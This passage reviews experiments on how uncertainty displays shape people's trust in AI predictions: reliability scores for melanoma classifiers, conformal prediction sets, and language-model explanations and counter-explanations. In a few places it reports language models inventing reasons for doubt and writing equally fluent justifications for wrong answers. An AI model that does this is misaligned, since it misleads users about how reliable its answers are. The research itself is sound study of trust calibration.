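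As in the experiment with four displays, an image network separates melanomas from nevi. Given a random melanoma and a random nevus, it scores the melanoma higher about 95% of the time. For each photograph, participants saw a panel with three cues:

- a melanoma score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the network considers melanoma more likely
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the photograph fits the training data better
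- a heat map, with an outline of the mole drawn by a human expert

The heat map comes from Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank image into the picture and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the network's output along the way.

Katzke and colleagues do not make clear whether the melanoma score is a probability or a rescaled logit. Neither paper reports the score's calibration, so a score of 98 may not mean a 98% chance of melanoma.

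### Nearest neighbours in every layer

A neural network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The reliability score uses a variant of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method from 2018, which compares these lists with those of the training photographs:

1. It runs the new photograph through the network and records the list of numbers at each layer.
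2. In each layer, it finds the k training photographs with the closest lists.
3. It calculates how consistent the results are from layer to layer.

Katzke and colleagues do not give the formula, but a simple version would be the percentage of neighbours, across all layers, whose label matches the prediction. Suppose k is 10, the network has five layers, and it predicts "melanoma" for two photographs. For the first, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10 of the neighbours in the five layers are melanomas, which is 46 out of 50 and gives a reliability score of 92. For the second, the counts are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 9, which is 20 out of 50 and gives a score of 40.

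The two photographs look much the same in the last layer, so both could have a melanoma score of 98. The reliability score shows that one of them resembled mostly nevi until the final step. Unlike NeutroSENSE's indeterminacy score, which uses only the class probabilities, the reliability score draws on the training data, so it may reveal epistemic uncertainty that the melanoma score misses.

However, a score that counts only the neighbours' labels can be misleadingly high, because every photograph has nearest neighbours, however distant they are. A picture of a coffee stain might have ten melanomas as its nearest neighbours in every layer, and would then score highly.

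Neighbours can also share a misleading feature. Katzke and colleagues cite research in which surgeons' ink marks on the skin changed a network's predictions, because the marks were more common beside dangerous moles in the training data. A harmless mole with an ink mark could have melanomas with ink marks as its neighbours in every layer. The panel would then show a high melanoma score and a high reliability score for a wrong prediction.

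Neither paper tests whether predictions with low reliability scores are wrong more often, so a user cannot know how seriously to take a low score.

### A melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11

Ventura and colleagues deliberately included cases with conflicting cues. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map overlapped with the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was only 11.

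The overlap shows that the network used the mole and not the background, so it would help to expose a classifier like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. But it is not evidence for melanoma, because melanomas and nevi both lie inside their outlines. Measuring it also requires an expert's outline of the mole, which someone photographing a mole at home would not have.

The score of 98 is the only evidence for melanoma. The low reliability score is a reason to give that evidence less weight, but not to think the mole is harmless. An invented table shows how the two scores might combine. Each entry is the share of past photographs that turned out to show melanomas.

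| Melanoma score | Reliability above 50 | Reliability below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 95% | 60% |
| Below 5 | 1% | 15% |

On these figures, the conflicting case has a 60% chance of being a melanoma instead of 95%, but the person should see a doctor either way. With a melanoma score of 2, however, low reliability would raise the chance from 1% to 15%, which could lead the person to make an appointment instead of waiting. A lay user may therefore need the reliability score most when the prediction is reassuring.

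Developers could compile a table like this from past cases. Without one, a user can't tell whether a reliability score of 11 lowers the chance of melanoma from 95% to 60% or only to 94%. Ventura and colleagues mention that their data could show how participants rated the conflicting cases, but they do not analyse this.

### Five introductions and five sets of cases

All participants lived in the UK. They learned the ABCDE rule, how to read the panel and how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of five introductions:

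- no example predictions
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration of the system's limitations

The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole can greatly change the prediction and the other cues.

Participants were also randomly assigned one of five sets of 15 cases. Each set contained a confident correct prediction, a confident incorrect one, a very uncertain one, three with conflicting cues and nine that the researchers drew mostly at random. For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a bonus. Participants did not have to make a diagnosis, so the study measured trust but not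 reliance.

### What affected the ratings

Only the introduction that disclosed the limitations had a reliable effect, and it raised trust. People who saw the demonstration gave average ratings of about 73 for trust and 75 for accuracy, compared with 67 and 69 among people who saw no examples. Most of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI. In a questionnaire about the system as a whole, the differences between groups disappeared after the same adjustment.

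Higher ratings are better calibrated only if they are closer to how often the system is right. A trust rating of 73 is closer than 67 if 75% of predictions are right, but further away if 65% are. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and the share of right predictions in each participant's own set. The two groups differed significantly in calibration on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for accuracy.

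The demonstration may not have caused the effect. People who saw it did not differ significantly from those who saw one example of each kind, and the demonstration was the only difference between these two introductions. The study provides clearer evidence for using a full introduction instead of a minimal one than for warning people about limitations.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but this was a weak test. Their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results, so the researchers could only analyse how the level of trust changed. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they had only the panel to learn from.

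The set of cases mattered at least as much as the introduction. It accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introductions added 5.4%. For the distance between ratings and benchmarks, the figures were about 31% and 3%. The researchers conclude that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

Some of that 31% may arise only because the predictions are more accurate in some sets than in others. Suppose everyone rates every prediction 70, and the predictions are right 75% of the time in one set and 55% in another. The distances are then 5 and 15, so the set explains all of the variation in distance even though nobody noticed a difference. The 6.4% is better evidence that participants responded to what they saw.

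Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants seem to have barely distinguished between the three. Researchers who ask only one of these questions may lose little information, but they should be careful about claiming to have measured trust in particular.

On average, people's trust ratings were close to the share of correct predictions they had seen. But the analysis averages each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so someone could match that share by giving every prediction the same rating, just as the bank's program gave every applicant a score of 0.8.

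The study's main limitation is that every participant saw the reliability score, so it cannot show whether the score helps. Testing that would require a group with the same panel but no reliability score. Another group could see randomly chosen scores, to test whether people follow any number labeled as a reliability score.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

A display can also show how often the model was right in similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The classifier was right 80% of the time.

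The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the classifier would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions, for example about age and then about working hours. The researchers treated people in the same group as similar, and the display showed the classifier's accuracy for that group, such as 82.5%.

Each participant judged 40 people and learned the right answer after each one. The table shows average accuracy for the five groups.

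| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They were also slightly more accurate than the classifier, which got 32 of the 40 cases right. Knowing the classifier's overall accuracy could not help participants decide which eight predictions to reject, because the figure was 80% for every case.

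A later article by Nikolos Gurney and four co-authors, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), evidently describes the same experiment and recommends that medical systems show users the AI's accuracy on similar cases. Its abstract calls this information especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The abstract does not mention that people shown an ordinary confidence score did at least as well overall.

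The 2025 study also found that people were more likely to follow a wrong prediction when it was shown with a misleadingly high figure. The researchers chose eight wrong predictions, four with a misleadingly high confidence score and accuracy on similar cases, and four with suitably low values for both. For the errors with high figures, the odds of following the prediction were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases, as with the prediction alone. For the errors with low figures, the odds were about 0.6 times those with the prediction alone, whichever figure was shown.

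If people follow 80% of both kinds of error when they see only the prediction, these odds mean that they would follow about 92% of the errors with a misleadingly high figure when shown a confidence score, and 88% when shown accuracy on similar cases. For errors with a low figure, the rates would be about 71% and 69%. Both displays helped people catch errors with a low figure but made them more likely to follow the others. Accuracy on similar cases did slightly less harm than the confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance.

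The participants were lay people guessing incomes, so applying this to physicians is a large extrapolation. Still, "right in 82.5% of similar cases" has an obvious advantage over "reliability 11" because the user can read it as a chance of being right. The percentage's usefulness depends on how well the decision tree groups similar cases. When half of the classifier's predictions were right, the tree distinguished right from wrong predictions 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. As with Venn-Abers prediction, a beekeeper could end up in a group of people with quite different jobs.

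### A map of uncertain regions

A map can show where a model is uncertain across a whole dataset. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested Unsupervised DeepView, which draws each image as a dot and colours the regions it estimates to be certain or uncertain. An image counts as uncertain if the model is unsure of its class or if a small manipulation could easily change the prediction. Beside the map, users see examples of certain and uncertain images.

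The 196 participants imagined choosing a program to recognise handwritten digits. All of them first compared two models by their percentage accuracy. They trusted the model with 90% accuracy on validation data more than the one with 80%, even though the 90% model's other accuracy figure was slightly lower. About half of the participants then compared two more models with the same percentages but different maps. They trusted the model whose map showed less uncertainty about 0.6 points more on a six-point scale.

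Newen and colleagues regard this as support for trust calibration. But the preferred model differed in two ways. Its map had fewer uncertain dots, and the digits it marked as uncertain really were badly written. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 looked at the number of uncertain dots and 29 at the individual examples. Counting uncertain dots is risky, because an overconfident model would have few of them and could look better.

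The map did not make people more satisfied with the explanation than percentages alone, nor did it raise their trust. The researchers call the higher mistrust of the map significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their own limit of 0.05. Some participants found the background colours confusing. The experiment asked people to choose between models, so it doesn't show whether a map would help them judge a single prediction.

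### How conformal prediction builds a set

Instead of adding a number or a map, a system can show several possible classes. Conformal prediction builds a prediction set that contains the true class at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want a rate of 90% and have 99 labelled photographs that they did not use for training. A common version of the method then works in three steps:

1. For each of these photographs, they subtract the network's probability for the true class from 1. A probability of 0.80 gives a value of 0.20.
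2. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, they include every class whose value is at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

If the network gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.48 for melanoma, 0.30 for nevus, 0.17 for a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.05 for another skin cancer, the set contains the first three. If it gives 0.93 to nevus, the set contains only nevus. A larger set therefore indicates more uncertainty.

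The 90% rate follows from exchangeability, the same assumption that Venn-Abers prediction makes. If the new photograph comes from the same population as the other 99, the value for its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set contains the true class.

This guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities. If the network is overconfident, it will give some true classes very low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. As *Beyond Procedure* (2026) explains, the average size of the sets depends on the classifier's accuracy and calibration. With a poor classifier, the sets can still meet the 90% guarantee but may be too large to be useful.

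A small set can still be wrong. If the network assigns nevus a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a melanoma, the set contains only nevus. The guarantee allows such errors because it holds only on average over many photographs. Suppose 80% of photographs are easy and their sets contain the true class 97.5% of the time, while sets for the hard 20% contain it only 60% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 90%, but the set for a patient with an unusual mole is much less likely than that to contain the true class.

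Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that applied research sometimes mistakes this average for a statement about an individual. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, which applies the method to skin lesions, comes close to this error. It recommends the sets for personalised healthcare on the grounds that they give each individual an uncertainty bound.

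Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set does not show how likely each of its members is. A doctor who sees "melanoma, nevus" could act on the worst possibility, choose the diagnosis that best fits the patient or order a test. The set alone does not determine which is best, but a calibrated probability lets the doctor weigh the risks.

A prediction set also doesn't replace a warning that a case is unfamiliar. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* explains that researchers usually associate prediction sets with aleatoric uncertainty, because the sets grow where classes overlap. A photo of a coffee stain could still get a set containing only "melanoma". A reliability score that measured distance from the training data might flag the photo.

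### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with fixed lists of the model's top three classes. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: recognising objects that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, or deciding what kind of thing a name referred to. In each task, a third had no help, a third saw the fixed lists and a third saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

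People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single class. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 classes, so they left fewer wrong options to choose from.

However, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, and it was more accurate than people with conformal sets at classifying both emotions and names. People with the sets did better than the model's top prediction only in the object task. The experiment did not include a group that saw one prediction with a confidence score, so it cannot show whether a set is better than that usual display.

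Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants labeled photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. They saw either no prediction, the top prediction with its score, the top ten with scores, or a conformal set without scores. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs were distorted, for example by blur or simulated snow, so they differed from the images used to build the sets.

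On easy distorted photographs, people were right 89.6% of the time when shown the top prediction, 85.7% when shown the top ten and 79.5% when shown a conformal set. The sets' lack of scores may have put them at a disadvantage. The order changed on hard distorted photographs. The table groups these hard photographs by the average size of their conformal sets and compares how often each display contained the right class with how often people chose it.

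| Display | Right class shown (sets of about 30) | People right | Right class shown (sets of about 91) | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets clearly helped when they contained about 30 classes. When they contained about 91, people did no better than without any prediction, but the other displays made them do worse. Showing more alternatives does not prevent overreliance if the right one is missing. Showing the top ten lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 30.1%, probably because people looked for the answer in a list that usually did not contain it.

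The sets' success also depended on these particular photographs. Distortion breaks the exchangeability assumption, so the sets were not guaranteed to contain the right class 90% of the time. Across other selections of distorted photographs, the researchers found that the sets contained it about 80% of the time.

Follow-up work has used simulated users to study what people might gain from a set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which deals with plant and animal photographs, compares an expert who always recognises the right class when it is in the set with a guesser who picks a member at random. If a set has 30 members and a 90% chance of containing the right class, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 3%. Zhang and colleagues' participants fell between the two, and were right 45.1% of the time with sets of about that size.

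When a classifier sorts moles into only two classes, melanoma and nevus, a set that contains both rules nothing out. A dermatologist may still be able to tell which it is, but a lay person would be close to guessing and should treat the set as a reason to see a doctor.

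## Written explanations from language models

A written explanation usually gives reasons to believe a prediction, whereas a prediction set or a reliability score shows how much to doubt it. In the skin experiment with four displays, text from a language model raised lay people's accuracy most when the classifier was right and lowered their accuracy most when the classifier was wrong. Studies of other tasks have tested whether readers notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer, and which kinds of explanation help them notice.

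### Explanations of hate-speech labels

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis from LUT University in Finland, studied explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications. Eight participants saw each one in four versions:

- the label from BERT, an older language model, with no explanation
- an explanation that a GPT model wrote on its own
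- an explanation that the GPT model wrote after receiving BERT's label
- a GPT explanation that also drew on SHAP attributions for individual words

Participants rated every version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, trustworthiness and faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model produced its prediction), giving 9,600 ratings in total.

The GPT explanations scored significantly higher than the bare label on all three scales. But trust hardly depended on whether the classification was correct. For wrong classifications, it was 96 to 98% as high as for correct ones. This may be partly because people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a label counted as wrong may have looked right to the reader. The ratings also came from only eight people.

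Participants also could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The correlation between their faithfulness ratings and the thesis's measure of faithfulness was below 0.03. Adding SHAP attributions raised these ratings slightly, by about 0.17 points, but did not make participants any better at judging faithfulness.

The measure is questionable, however, because it comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that justified their labels. An explanation that mentions those words gives a person's reasons, but BERT may have based its prediction on other words. The result therefore shows that readers' ratings did not follow the annotators' reasons, but it is weaker evidence that readers would fail to notice when an explanation misdescribes how BERT made its prediction.

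### Visual puzzles in three stages

Ratings do not show how people use an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that measured the decisions of science and engineering students, who earned money for each right answer. The first two used puzzles like those in intelligence tests, in which eight panels of shapes follow a hidden rule and the solver chooses the missing ninth from eight options.

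In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. In one half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model, provided the answer and a written explanation. In the other half, DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, provided the answer, with a heat map as the explanation.

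| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Showing people the AI's answer made them more accurate, but their confidence rose only when an explanation was added. The explanation did not improve their accuracy or help them tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. With it, accuracy stayed at 33.7% where the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% where it was right.

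The rise in confidence is small, and the written explanations may not account for all of it, because the figures combine them with the heat maps. Nobody went through a third stage without an explanation, so some people may have become more confident simply because they had another chance to think.

When students' first answers differed from the AI's, those with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest.

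### Recovering from the AI's errors

In the second experiment, 100 other students each attempted ten hard puzzles, with one answer per puzzle. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer by itself, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with a probability for each of the eight options. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in every group.

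Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, students found the right answer 16.2% of the time with a written explanation and 37.5% of the time with probabilities. These were the lowest and highest rates among the four AI displays, but the differences between the displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

With 20 people in each group, a p-value of 0.055 is inconclusive and does not show that the displays work equally well. The bigger problem is that the groups solved different puzzles. One group saw written explanations supporting Claude's wrong answers, and the other saw probabilities alongside DCNet's wrong answers. Claude may have failed on puzzles that people also find harder, so the gap could have arisen even if the form of the explanation made no difference.

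If the gap is real, a plausible reason is that someone who distrusts the AI's choice among eight options still has to find the right one. A list of probabilities shows which option the AI ranked second, but a text defending the first choice may not mention it.

Overall accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the four AI displays, which did not differ significantly. Nearly all of the benefit came from the AI's answer. The probabilities were DCNet's raw softmax scores, without temperature scaling, yet they contained information that people did not fully use. The researchers calculated that the students who achieved 60.5% would have reached 69.5% if the system had imposed the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

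### Law-school questions

The third experiment had the opposite result. It used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Eighty students each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six. The table shows how often the students were right.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
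| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the group shown the language model's text did best both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and it was the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Its overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of each group shown another display. The evidence on recovery alone is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for overall accuracy. Two different measures are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so one may be a copying error.

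Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one, where the reader must translate sentences back into shapes. They also report that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would explain why probabilities helped so little. They acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

Another possible cause is that the two models received different instructions. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the logic behind its best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options in a sentence or two and say how it related to the argument. They showed the output unedited. Students who received a wrong AI answer therefore probably also saw a short comment on the right one, which made the explanation much closer to a comparison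 of the options than to a defence of one answer.

Such comments may also have helped participants understand the answer options. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, paid in Israeli shekels, and required good English but did not test it, so some participants may have been reading the LSAT questions in a second language. A plain restatement of each option would be useful to them even if the AI's choice were wrong.

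### Why fluent text reads as confidence

An explanation like those for the puzzles gives the points in favour of one answer, in order and in complete sentences, and readers have to think of any objections themselves. As in the skin experiment, the wording can be equally confident whether the prediction is nearly certain or close to a guess.

Expressions of doubt do not solve this unless they reflect the model's actual uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to explain one answer in several tones. The question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer, velocity, was correct. When told to sound sure, the model wrote that the carts would move with the same final velocity. When told to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, writing that the carts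 might not be going in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Language models can justify wrong answers as readily as right ones. For an experiment on science questions and medical diagnoses in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had GPT-4o write a supporting explanation for every option of every problem, right or wrong. One of the researchers then checked that each explanation supported its option.

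If a classifier's explanations sound confident equally often for right and wrong predictions, their tone doesn't help a reader tell which predictions are right. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 cases right, and its explanations sound confident for 90% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 63 right predictions and 27 wrong ones have confident-sounding explanations, so a reader who sees such an explanation should put the chance that the prediction is right at 63/90, or 70%, the same as without it. If the explanations sounded confident for only 9 of the 30 wrong predictions, the chance would be 63/72, or about 88%. Among people, a fluent and detailed answer often comes from someone who knows the subject, so readers have some reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, but this habit can mislead them when a language model wrote the text.

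### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much readers' confidence differs from the model's. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, and did not show it to participants.

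People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expected the models to perform as they typically do on exams would have looked overconfident.

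A second measure, which does not depend on the overall level of confidence, is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Most of the models' usable information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach the reader.

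The researchers then varied the explanations for 179 of the participants. Each explanation expressed one of three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and had one of three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

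People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Trust rose with each increase in length, from nine words up. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the tone regardless of the model's confidence in its answer.

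Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, interprets this as readers mistaking length for expertise. Koch adds that people may find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. The experiment did not test either idea. The review also describes an experiment in which people who used a language model on LSAT-style problems scored about 3 points higher than a baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

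Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if an explanation's tone matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when an unsure model had used unsure wording. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, since nobody has yet seen such explanations throughout a session. But it suggests that the problem is more the mismatch between wording and confidence than the use of words itself.

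However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. As in the income experiment, knowing which predictions to doubt was not enough to improve people's answers when they had no better answer themselves.

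### Explanations that cite evidence

Readers who know the subject can make better use of an explanation, especially when it includes details they can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with 16 AI agents. Each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

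In one round, one agent agreed with the players' first answer with 95% confidence, while the other proposed a different answer with 80% confidence. One player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the second agent had based its explanation on the wording of the question. The team switched to the second agent's answer and was right, although that agent had reported lower confidence.

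The researchers compared 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted correct answers and which predicted the players' choices. Whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question was the best predictor of correctness, at 76%. The presence of quotation marks best predicted what players chose, at 70%, although it did little to predict correctness. Players also favoured explanations that repeated words from the question. Only the use of specific evidence ranked high as a predictor of both correctness and players' choices.

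Telling a model to cite evidence is therefore promising, but the study cannot show that it would work. The agents chose how to write their explanations, and those that used evidence well may also have had better answers or easier questions. GPT-4o rated how well each text used evidence, and it may have given higher ratings where it recognised the right answer. Rewarding citations might also just produce more quotations, including in explanations of wrong answers. In the skin experiment, the text about the benign mole cited features that were partly visible in the photograph, yet it supported the wrong diagnosis.

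Teams also based few of their choices on explanations. When the agents disagreed or offered no agreed answer, and at least one available answer was right, teams relied mainly on their own knowledge. They relied on an explanation about 30 times and were right in 83% of those cases. They relied on confidence scores about 11 times and were right in 6, but with so few cases the comparison is only tentative.

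### Counter-explanations when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a different approach using counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it altogether. For example, a counter-explanation might be that bronchitis is the most likely diagnosis but one symptom would also fit another condition. The researchers showed these texts only when a user's trust was high, on the theory that people stop checking the AI's answers then.

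Each participant worked through 30 problems. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Graduates answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a described patient. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. One version had calibrated confidence scores and was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time.

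People's trust after one problem strongly predicted what they did on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The study mainly compared people who never saw counter-explanations with people who saw them whenever their trust was above 8. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. In high-trust cases where the user had initially disagreed with the AI, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. Underreliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit.

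Always showing a counter-explanation helped less. With the overconfident AI, it left high-trust users worse off than showing none. The researchers suspect that people stop reading counter-explanations closely once they expect them.

Ordinary supporting explanations also helped when shown only to users whose trust was below 5. Underreliance fell by 13 to 31%, and accuracy rose by 10 to 19%. One-sided explanations can therefore persuade sceptical readers to accept correct answers, even though they also encourage trusting readers to accept errors.

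Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Users had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could answer. In a separate test on science questions, a 10-second pause with no added text also improved decisions when trust was high. Showing users a message that the AI was thinking did not improve decisions when trust was low, so delay alone does not always help.

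The last experiment replaced the simulation with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now dated. The model answered each science question ten times. Its most common answer became the prediction, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. When users' trust was high, they saw the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Overreliance in these cases was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in a group without explanations. Unlike ordinary explanations, these depend on the model's uncertainty, because users can see a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten runs reached the other answer.

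Using this outside an experiment would require knowing how much a person trusts the system at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier problems, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. None scored above 0.5 on a measure of how well they detected high or low trust, where 1 is perfect. For now, users would have to keep reporting how much they trust the system, and many would never learn whether its earlier predictions had been right.

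## Explanations of why the model is unsure

An explanation of uncertainty identifies why a model is uncertain about a prediction, whereas a counter-explanation gives reasons the prediction might be wrong. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.55 learns only that the prediction is uncertain. If the display adds that the uncertainty comes from the applicant's seasonal income, the officer knows to ask for several years of accounts.

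### Reasons for doubt in a fact-checking task

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people decide when to use a language model's verdict. The experiment is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older, mid-sized open model, classified claims from fact-checking websites as true or false based on two short documents per claim.

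One group of participants saw explanations of the model's uncertainty. The researchers produced these with a method that Sun and three co-authors describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. It compares the claim with each document, and the documents with each other, and picks out pairs of phrases that influence the model's certainty.
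2. It labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives three pairs to the model, with some worked examples, and instructs it to explain how each pair affects its certainty.

The researchers then made small edits, mainly to give the texts a similar structure and length.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model labeled it "false" with 31% certainty. According to the uncertainty explanation, one phrase in the first document contradicted the claim, which raised certainty, and two others matched the claim's wording, which lowered it. But the document repeated that wording only to refute the claim.

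A second group saw explanations that the same model wrote for the verdict. For the windmill, the main reason was that a turbine on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it. A third group saw a sentence that restated the verdict and its certainty. Everyone saw the certainty score and could open both documents with a click.

The 208 participants, about 70 per group, were crowdworkers who imagined their job was to publish assessments of claims. For each of eight claims, they had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people whether the claims were true, but many focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

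The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four, and its certainty was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones. High-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were therefore both right half the time. This table shows how often participants used the AI's verdict.

| AI's verdict | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
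| Wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

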